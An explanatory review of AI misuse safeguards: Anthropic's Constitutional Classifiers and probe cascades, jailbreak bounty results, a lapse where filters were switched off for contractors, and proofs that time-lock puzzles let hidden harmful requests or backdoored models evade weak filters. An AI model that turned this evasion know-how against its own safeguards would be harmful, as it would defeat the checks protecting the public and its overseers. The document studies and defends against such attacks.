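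These results have little bearing on whether filtering can remove factual knowledge from text that people wrote. The theorem doesn't apply to such text because a human author doesn't share the student's parameters, and a model can learn a fact about a virus from it only if the fact appears in some recognisable form. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored close to chance on the completion test of dual-use biology, which suggests that they learned little of that knowledge from the remaining documents. Synthetic data from a related model that has learned the subject is a harder case. The letter-counting result shows that some abilities can pass through unrelated answers, but counting letters is a general skill, and the experiment did not test whether specialised facts can pass the same way.

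## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: screening inputs and outputs

A developer who can't be sure what a model learned in training can still check its conversations as they happen. Anthropic does this with Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that read users' questions and the answers from its chatbot, Claude. They block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first generation appeared in 2025, and a second, which needs much less computing power, followed in 2026.

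In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, single approaches that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. They reason that a novice attempting a complex process needs help with many steps and can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so an attack that occasionally extracts one answer is much less useful.

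### From written rules to training examples

The "constitution" is a list, written in ordinary language, of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Its rules for chemical weapons permit explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, but forbid content about acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the list of permitted content, a classifier tends to treat the whole subject as dangerous.

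Anthropic then turns the rules into training data:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions that cover every category in the rules, and then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by adding known styles of jailbreak.
4. A language model invents further attacks, which go into the training data as well.
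5. Developers add a large pool of harmless conversations, collected from contractors, to reduce false alarms.

Anthropic makes the classifiers by fine-tuning versions of Claude on examples generated from a set of rules. If a new danger appears, staff can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

The 2025 system has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's whole message and decides whether to block it. The output classifier's task is harder because chatbots show their answers as they write them, so it must judge unfinished replies.

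After each token t, the output classifier produces a score sₜ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system stops the reply. Training uses complete replies with a label y, which is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and minimises

loss = λ · (next-token loss) + Σ ℓ(y, pₜ), summed over all tokens t

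Here ℓ(y, pₜ) is −ln pₜ for a harmful reply and −ln(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so each token at which the classifier is confidently wrong adds a large penalty. The next-token loss preserves the classifier's ability to process language.

The prediction pₜ starts out equal to sₜ and gradually turns into the highest score so far:

pₜ = (1 − ω) · sₜ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₜ)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. The maximum matches how the classifier is used, because a single score above the threshold stops the reply. If the threshold is 0.7 and three tokens score 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, the system stops the reply at the second token, and the low third score makes no difference. If the reply was harmless, training should therefore penalise the 0.8. Sharma and colleagues don't use the maximum from the start because only the highest-scoring token would then affect each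 update, which can make training unstable.

### The 2025 bounty programme

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak and offered rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get answers to ten questions about weapons. Anthropic counted a question as answered if the reply contained at least half as much relevant detail as replies from a model without safeguards.

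None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report contained answers to more than five, and no participant's reports combined contained answers to more than six. Many of the highest-scoring replies also seem to have been less useful than their scores suggest, because participants learned to exploit the automated grading.

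Sharma and colleagues use the best participant's result to estimate how much the classifiers would hinder someone attempting a long process. In a simplified version of their calculation, an attacker needs a detailed answer at each of ten steps and has a 60% chance of getting one each time. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This probably overstates the classifiers' protection because it assumes that the steps are independent, and an attack that works on one step may well work on the next.

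The prototype was unsuitable for public use because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The test also exposed a fault outside the classifiers that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to this fault.

Sharma and colleagues later replayed a sample of the participants' prompts to see how much each part of the system contributed:

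| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model's answers lacked the information the graders wanted 84% of the time, probably because participants had heavily reworded their questions. The classifiers were still far more effective than refusal training, which barely changed the result.

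### A version for everyday use

Anthropic made a more practical version by expanding the list of permitted content, adjusting the thresholds and using smaller classifiers. This version covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic tested it on 5,681 automatically generated jailbreak attempts of kinds that were not in the classifiers' training data. All of the attempts came from a set of prompts that had worked on a model without safeguards, so this test was harder for refusal training than the replay.

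| Measure | Refusal training only | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts blocked | 14% | 95% |
| Increase in refusals on ordinary traffic | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Added computing cost | – | 23.7% |

The refusal figure comes from 5,000 ordinary conversations, so the classifiers blocked about 19 more of them than Claude alone would have refused. When the rules also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same methods produced false alarms on about 1.74% of traffic.

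No version in 2025 was shown to be both practical and resistant to human attackers. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of people trying to break it but refused nearly half of all traffic, while the practical version had faced only automated attacks and a replay of old attacks. Automated attacks are a weaker test because software doesn't study the system and adapt to it as a determined person would.

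### Judging the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the two classifiers with one that evaluates the reply together with the request. The earlier output classifier evaluated the reply without the request, but a reply can look harmless alone and harmful next to the request that prompted it.

This exchange classifier was more robust than the pair it replaced but used 50% more compute, mainly because a larger model now processed the replies. The researchers therefore looked for a way to use it on fewer conversations.

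### How two stages save computing power

In a staged filter, a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

Let the strong classifier cost 1 unit per exchange. If the cheap one costs c units and passes on a share q of the traffic, the average cost is

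cost = c + q

Cunningham and colleagues first used a small language model, which needed about a third as much compute as the strong classifier and sent it about 10% of traffic. They later replaced the small model with a probe, which needs almost no compute and sent about 5.5% of traffic to the strong classifier.

| First stage | c | q | Average cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (strong classifier reads everything) | – | – | 1 |
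| Small language model | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Probe | about 0 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

When the first stage is a small language model, it accounts for about 77% of the total compute, so a better second stage would have saved little. Replacing that model with a probe cuts the total by a factor of about eight, which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report. The final system used about a fortieth as much compute as the original exchange classifier, partly because it had a more efficient second-stage model and better software.

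In the trial on ordinary traffic, the final system refused 0.05% of exchanges, or about 500 in a million. Out of the same million, the probe would pass on about 55,000 for further checking. If the probe had made the decision alone at the same threshold, it would have refused all 55,000.

### What the probe reads

A probe is a linear classifier on the internal activity of the model it protects. While Claude writes a reply, each of its layers represents the text so far as a list of numbers. Joining the lists from all layers gives one long list ψₜ for token t, and the probe computes

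zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

W contains one learned weight for each number in the list, and b is a constant. A high zₜ means the exchange looks harmful.

The probe adds little computation because Claude has already calculated ψₜ to write the reply. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

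The researchers had to solve two problems to make such a simple classifier work. One was that a single odd token could produce a high score and stop a harmless reply. They averaged scores over 16 consecutive tokens in training, so that only sustained high scores raise an alarm.

The other problem was that the labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to something harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each token's loss a weight that grows with its averaged score z̄ₜ:

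weight of token t = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ), summed over all tokens s in the exchange

If three tokens have averaged scores of −4, −4 and 3, their weights are about 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, and it learns mostly from the tokens it scores as most harmful. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on the worst false alarm. Developers want this because one false alarm is enough to cut off a reply.

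The best probe let through about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. It did better than the small language model previously used as the first stage and almost as well as the strong classifier. But it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions, which is one reason to have a second stage make the final decision.

### Why independent errors help

For the exchanges that the probe passes on, the system combines both scores:

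final score = 0.55 · (probe score) + 0.45 · (classifier score)

Averaging two classifiers' scores helps most when the classifiers make different mistakes. In an invented example, each classifier gives harmless exchanges an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 4, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the average of the two scores has a standard deviation of √((1 + ρ)/2). The developer sets the threshold so that the false-alarm rate is 0.1%.

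| System | Correlation of errors | Harmful exchanges missed |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | – | 18% |
| Average of two | 0.8 | 13% |
| Average of two | 0.5 | 6% |
| Average of two | 0 | 0.5% |

A second classifier helps little if it misses nearly the same content as the first, but an equally good one with unrelated errors catches almost all of what the first misses.

Cunningham and colleagues similarly found that the probe's scores were less correlated with the strong classifier's than the two language-model classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the strong classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two language models, and used less compute. This is probably because the probe uses Claude's own representation of the conversation, whereas a separate classifier has only the text. The researchers chose the weights for combining the scores on the same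 data they used to measure the result, which usually makes a method look better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well.

### Results of the 2026 system

Anthropic again paid people to attack each version, this time with eight questions. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

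| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and well established. If the system in the first row added about as much to Claude's running costs as the 2025 version did, the final system adds less than 1%.

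The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would turn up one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The rewards and questions also changed between rounds. Still, participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, and this time the system needed little enough computation and was permissive enough for public use. Testers with more expertise did find ways past the two-stage version, with considerable effort.

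The final system's refusal rate was 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% for Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design. They compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the fall look larger. The two intermediate systems had even lower refusal rates than the final one.

### False refusals of legitimate researchers

Even when the overall refusal rate is 0.05%, some users are refused more often than others. Suppose that 2,000 out of a million exchanges come from virologists, and that 400 of the 500 refusals are among them. The classifiers would then refuse 20% of the virologists' exchanges and almost none of anyone else's. These numbers are invented, but Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Because real attempts to build weapons are so rare, most of the people a filter stops may be harmless,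 as the earlier base-rate example showed.

Anthropic accepted a very high rate of false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in 2026. In Anthropic's tests, the model outperformed experts on some complex biological tasks and could have substantially helped someone develop a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company chose to launch the model with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users with no interest in biology.

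When the classifier detects a forbidden topic, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a model that is weaker at biology, and the user gets that model's answer. Anthropic calls this a fallback. False alarms do less harm this way than if the system refused outright, because a student who asks about cell division still gets a good explanation. The fallback is much less helpful to a researcher who needs the stronger model.

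On 7 August 2026 Anthropic replaced the classifier. Staff had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and generated new training data. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The reduction was mainly in everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means, and in education and clinical work. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement doesn't include a figure for how many it misses.

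The classifier still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A better classifier can't fully solve this, because the same request may be legitimate from one person and dangerous from another. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. As a safety margin, Anthropic also blocks some requests that resemble dangerous ones but are very probably harmless.

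Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified professionals access to several Claude models with classifiers that permit more biology content. This approach relies less on the classifiers and more on identity checks, which can also fail.

### Biology and cybersecurity in current models

Similar classifiers cover cybersecurity, where the same knowledge helps people attack and defend systems. Anthropic's system card for its 2026 models describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model weights. Fable 5, for general use, has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When the system card was published, Mythos 5 was available only to vetted organisations that defend critical software. The two score similarly on most tests, but where the classifiers intervene, Fable 5 scores about as well as the older Opus 4.8.

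OpenAI also uses a staged filter for biology. A fast classifier first detects whether a conversation concerns biology, and a model that uses more compute examines those that do. Anthropic's probe instead looks for signs of harm or a jailbreak. A topic detector is probably harder to fool because it only has to recognise the subject, but it has to send harmless biology conversations, such as those about students' homework, to the second model too.

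Classifiers are only one of Anthropic's safeguards. Its May 2025 plan also included monitoring conversations afterwards, controlling access, paying for reports of jailbreaks, gathering intelligence on attackers and responding quickly to new attacks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven categories, including biological misuse. All but one of the cases involved models less capable than Fable and Mythos. The stronger safeguards on these newer models may explain this, but the models were also available for less of the period, and the report covers only misuse that Anthropic noticed.

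### 133 million exchanges without the classifiers

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not been running on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to the company's risk report, as cited in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026).

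The cause was a software flag, meant only for internal use, that was set on contractor traffic and stopped the system from blocking anything. The flag also turned off logging, so suspicious exchanges were "not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", in the report's words. Monitoring conversations afterwards should have caught what the classifiers missed, but the flag disabled both layers at once, so the second layer added no protection.

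Most of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many lacked screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. The company acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with a vendor.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written and flag harmful biological content.

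| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 |
| Deliberate testing of the safeguards | 378 |
| Unexplained | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read the 62 unexplained transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the review depended on another classifier, and a well-disguised request might have escaped that one too. Someone posing as a tester could also have been among the 378.

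ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic now rates the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons in February 2026 as "low", after originally rating it "very low". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company's main concern is that similar gaps may exist elsewhere. In at least one other case, a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk from that incident to be low.

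Neither incident required a jailbreak. The thousands of hours of paid testing measured how hard it is to get past a classifier that is running, not how often it runs. To estimate the protection a filter gives, a developer also needs to know what share of traffic passes through it. Suppose a classifier stops 99% of attacks, but 5% of attackers find a route that it doesn't cover. About 6% of attacks then succeed, most of them through the uncovered route, and even a perfect classifier would only lower that figure to 5%.

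A constraint applied during training can't fail this way, because a misconfigured server can't give contractors access to knowledge the model never learned.

### What remains when someone holds the weights

Like other external filters, Constitutional Classifiers have no effect on a copy of the model that runs elsewhere. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show this most clearly, since they share the same weights and one is more restricted only because of the software around it.

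The probe reads Claude's internal activity but doesn't change it. Claude writes the same reply with or without the probe, so whoever runs the weights can leave it out. They can also leave out the second-stage classifier and the fallback to a weaker model.

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so for now the main danger is theft. thezvi points out that Anthropic's security standard for them still excludes attacks by nation states. Yet in arguing for strict biology safeguards, Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. The classifiers offer no protection if one of those states steals the model.

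Distillation is another way around the classifiers. If another company trains a model on Claude's answers, that model may gain some of Claude's abilities without the classifiers. The output classifier partly limits this by withholding the most dangerous answers, but a model can still learn general scientific reasoning from the harmless ones.

Someone who stole Claude's weights would still face its refusal training, but could remove it by fine-tuning. The only other obstacle would be gaps in the model's knowledge. The data filter that Chen and colleagues tested at Anthropic removed only part of a model's knowledge about dangerous weapons.

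## Mathematical limits on external filters

Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the final version of Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, but testing can't prove that none exists. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no external filter that uses little compute can work. They drew a broader conclusion in the title of their 2025 preprint, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

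### The gap in computing power

In these proofs, an input filter receives only the user's prompt, while an output filter receives both the prompt and the answer. Developers can train both filters on examples of the model's behaviour, but neither has access to the model's parameters or internal activity.

The theorem on input filters covers filters that take far fewer than t^ε computing steps, where t is the number of steps the model can take per token and ε is a constant between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and the model could take a trillion steps per token, t^ε would be a million.

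Real filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect, because a large filter adds cost and delays every reply. Ball and colleagues also argue in principle against a filter as capable as the model. If people trusted such a filter, they could use it instead of the model, and if they didn't, it would need a filter of its own.

### Prompts that a weak filter cannot recognise

Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, set out the theorem precisely. Take any model M and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, G. There is then a modified model M′ and a source of harmful prompts G′ such that:

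1. If G′ hides a harmful request m in a prompt, M′ answers almost exactly as M would answer m itself.
2. M′ answers nearly all innocent prompts exactly as M would.
3. No filter that takes far fewer than t^ε steps can tell prompts from G′ and G apart with more than a small advantage, δ.

The third condition limits the filter's recall:

recall on hidden requests ≤ false-alarm rate on innocent prompts + δ

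A filter that blocks 0.1% of innocent prompts can therefore block little more than 0.1% of the hidden harmful ones. Better training data wouldn't help, because the filter doesn't have enough computing time to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers introduced in 1996 as a way to send messages to the future. Creating such a puzzle is quick, but solving it takes a set number of steps that a computer has to perform one after another, so extra processors don't help. In the original version, the creator multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get n, and chooses a random number r. The solution is the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n:

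r^(2^t) mod n

As far as anyone knows, a solver who has only r and n must start with r and, t times in a row, square the number and take the remainder after division by n. The creator can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 1,000, so that n = 77. The solver needs 1,000 squarings. The creator calculates that 2^1000 leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 60, so the creator needs only four squarings to reach 2^16, which leaves the same solution, 9, when divided by 77. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can factor n.

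In the proof, a prompt generator, G′, encodes a harmful request in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. The model, M′, can run long enough to solve the puzzle, but the filter can't. Without solving it, the filter can't distinguish the puzzle from the random variation among innocent prompts.

### Artificial models and real ones

M′ is an artificial model with a special mode for finding and solving puzzles. The theorem shows that no input filter that uses little computation works for every possible model. Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that it doesn't show that any particular deployed model can be jailbroken. The result matters most to people who must filter a model they can't inspect and don't trust, such as a regulator or a business customer. A company that trained its own model has less reason to worry about a hidden puzzle-solving mode.

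The preprint also covers models that cooperate with malicious users. If the model and user share a secret key, or the model has a public encryption key, hidden requests can get past any filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual mathematical standard for a practical computation. This includes filters that run for longer than the model.

Ball and colleagues defend their artificial examples by pointing to the history of cryptography. In 2016, for instance, attackers stole over $60 million by exploiting a weakness in Ethereum smart contracts that had once seemed purely theoretical. The researchers also tested two small filters from 2024 on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, first unchanged and then in several disguised forms:

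| Filter | Unchanged prompts let through | Disguised prompts let through |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 34% | 66–88% |
| ShieldGemma | 79% | 78–92% |

These filters already missed many undisguised jailbreaks, so the results are a poor guide to stronger systems. A related attack did get forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025). It exploited the gap in computing power without using real cryptography. Once developers know about a particular disguise, they can train a filter to recognise it, but they cannot do this for the prompts in the theorem.

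### Harm that is invisible in the answer

An output filter sees the answer as well as the prompt. Ball and colleagues define a harm measure H, which scores each answer by the harm it eventually causes in the world, with 0 for a harmless answer. Neither the model nor the filter can consult H during use, though both may have trained on past examples. Their example of a harmful answer is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients to cut costs.

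They prove that for every harmless model M, there is a modified model M′ and a harm measure H′ such that H′ rates answers from M′ as harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from M's answers. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The proof again uses time-lock puzzles. M′ hides a locked message in an ordinary-looking answer, and only H′ has enough time to open it.

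The proof's setting is realistic in that some consequences are hard to foresee, but the harm is artificial because it comes entirely from the hidden message. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Plain-language instructions for making a weapon are much closer to that case than the business plan is. An output filter can still read a plain answer, however cleverly the user hides the request. The theorem is more relevant to long-term plans and advice, whose effects may not be clear from the text.

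In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) object that the proof lets the adversary redefine both the model and the meaning of harm. Under their definitions, a model like M′ would fail even without an attacker, because it would give harmful answers to innocent prompts.

They also prove that if a model reliably gives helpful answers under attack, and a separate filter reliably judges whether answers are harmless, the combined system is secure on both counts. This supports building the two parts separately, but it assumes a reliable filter and doesn't show how to make one. Villa and colleagues describe the filter as similar in complexity to the model and, citing the earlier theorems, suggest that this may be unavoidable. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, since a separate filter may work but may need a lot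 of compute.

### Filters that rewrite prompts

A mitigation filter can change a prompt before passing it on, which might destroy a hidden request without detecting it. Ball and colleagues show that this can fail too. Their argument draws on watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify text as a particular model's work. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, a hidden request can survive them in much the same way. For some models, a filter limited to those edits will therefore let harmful requests through.

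No known watermark survives every possible edit, so the theorem doesn't rule out filters that rewrite prompts more drastically. But the more a filter changes a prompt, the more likely it is to lose details that honest users need.

### Can judgment be separated from intelligence?

In the preprint, Ball and colleagues conclude that an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. They apply this to "Scientist AI", a system proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that would explain the world without pursuing goals and could check other AI systems' actions. Bengio's group accepts that such a guard must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system. One possible answer is that people who want an AI agent still need the untrusted system, because the guard isn't designed to act.

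The conclusion is broader than the theorems, which prove that some models defeat external filters, not that most do. Several kinds of separate safeguard also remain possible under the theorems.

The main theorem on input filters doesn't cover a filter with as much computing power as the model, although Marinov and Fitzgerald note that prompts designed against such a filter might still fool it. Even a filter with 1% of the model's computing power may fall outside the theorem. In the earlier example, it could take 10 billion steps, far above the limit of a million. But cryptographers believe that solving the puzzle takes close to the full t steps, so a smaller gap in computing power might be enough to fool a filter in practice.

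Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. Their theorems don't establish this for ordinary models. Equal resources also wouldn't always be enough, because the theorem on output filters applies even to filters stronger than the model.

A filter that reads the model's internal activity could help more. M′ has to unlock a hidden request before answering it, so the unlocked request must exist in its internal activity. A probe like Anthropic's could in principle detect it without repeating the unlocking. The theorems don't cover such filters, and Ball and colleagues argue that auditors should have access to a model's internals. But access doesn't guarantee detection. According to SoS-VO's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, a summary of a Quanta Magazine article, researchers have shown how to plant hidden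 triggers in relatively simple models, and detecting these triggers is as hard as breaking modern encryption.

### Making misuse expensive

An imperfect filter can still be useful if finding a new exploit takes more resources than attackers have. To achieve this, Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that developers keep searching for new jailbreaks, update their guardrails and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

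In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) supports this advice with a proof based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unprovable. He concludes that some prompt will evade any finite set of guardrails. But the unprovable statement in his argument is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a given prompt, and a filter can block a harmful prompt without proving anything about that length. A filter that blocked every prompt would also contradict his conclusion, though it would be useless. The advice is sensible whether or not the proof succeeds.

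In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested whether more filtering could eliminate harmful answers. Some of their filters collected several answers from a model and chose the one that looked safest. The rate of harmful answers fell as the filters made more queries, but levelled off above zero for every model.

Suppose each answer has a 20% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, and the filter never misjudges one. The chance that all five answers in a set are harmful is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, and it keeps falling as the set grows. A harm rate that levels off therefore suggests that the filters made mistakes, or that some prompts nearly always led to harmful answers. It is weak evidence of a fundamental limit, particularly because the researchers identified harm by keywords. They suggest that eliminating the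 remaining harmful answers may require changing what the model can represent.

### Models that never learned the harmful knowledge

The theorem on input filters assumes that M would give harmful answers to some prompts. M′ responds to a hidden request as M would if the request were not hidden, so if M never learned the relevant biology, the user gets an answer that lacks it. Vassilev similarly limits his result to systems that contain undesirable information. O'Brien and colleagues found that a gap in knowledge offers less protection if the prompt supplies the missing facts. It offers none against harms that require no special knowledge, such as insults.

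Training-side constraints have mathematical limits of their own. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that removing all information about a subject doesn't guarantee that a model will be slow to learn it. One of their examples is a model with two parameters, a and b:

f(x) = a · b · x

The input x is either 1 or −1, and the right answer is x. If a = 0, the model always answers 0, so its answers contain no information about the right one. If b = 1, a single training update of step size 1 raises a to 1, and the model is then always right. If b = 0, both gradients are zero and the model never learns. The two versions give identical answers before training, so testing those answers can't predict how quickly each version will learn.

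The researchers then retested the *Deep Ignorance* models on WMDP-Bio. They changed the filtered model's parameters in a way that left its answers the same but made it learn faster. The table shows average accuracy after 293 fine-tuning updates:

| Model | Questions used in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with changed parameters | 69.3% | 54.0% |

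A similar change made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the original filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the tamper resistance reported for these models was an artefact of how their parameters were represented. The results don't fully support this, because the filtered model with changed parameters still scored six points below the unfiltered one on questions it hadn't seen. That gap is uncertain, since each model had only three runs and their scores varied by several points. The test was also much shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' test, which ran for 10,000 steps. Still, the results show that the resistance measured in one fine-tuning test may not hold in another.

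Unlearning has a different limit. Ideally, a model that has unlearned some data would behave as if it had trained only on the rest. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) proves that methods using only the forget data can't always achieve this. The paper considers two simple linear models trained on the same datasets in different orders. Each unlearning step multiplies part of the difference between the models. If that part grew by 10% per step, it would be about 117 times as large after 50 steps. The two models therefore can't both end up close to the same retrained model.

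The theorem doesn't cover large language models or methods that also train on the retain domain. Yu and colleagues did find a similar pattern in language models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. After unlearning, the change in the models' mathematics scores varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order of training.

Like the theorems on filters, these results rule out a general guarantee but don't measure how often safeguards fail in practice. Rosati and colleagues describe their result as a limit on certification, not on the usefulness of filtering or unlearning. It applies to people who can train the model further, and information missing from the model still limits those who can only write prompts.
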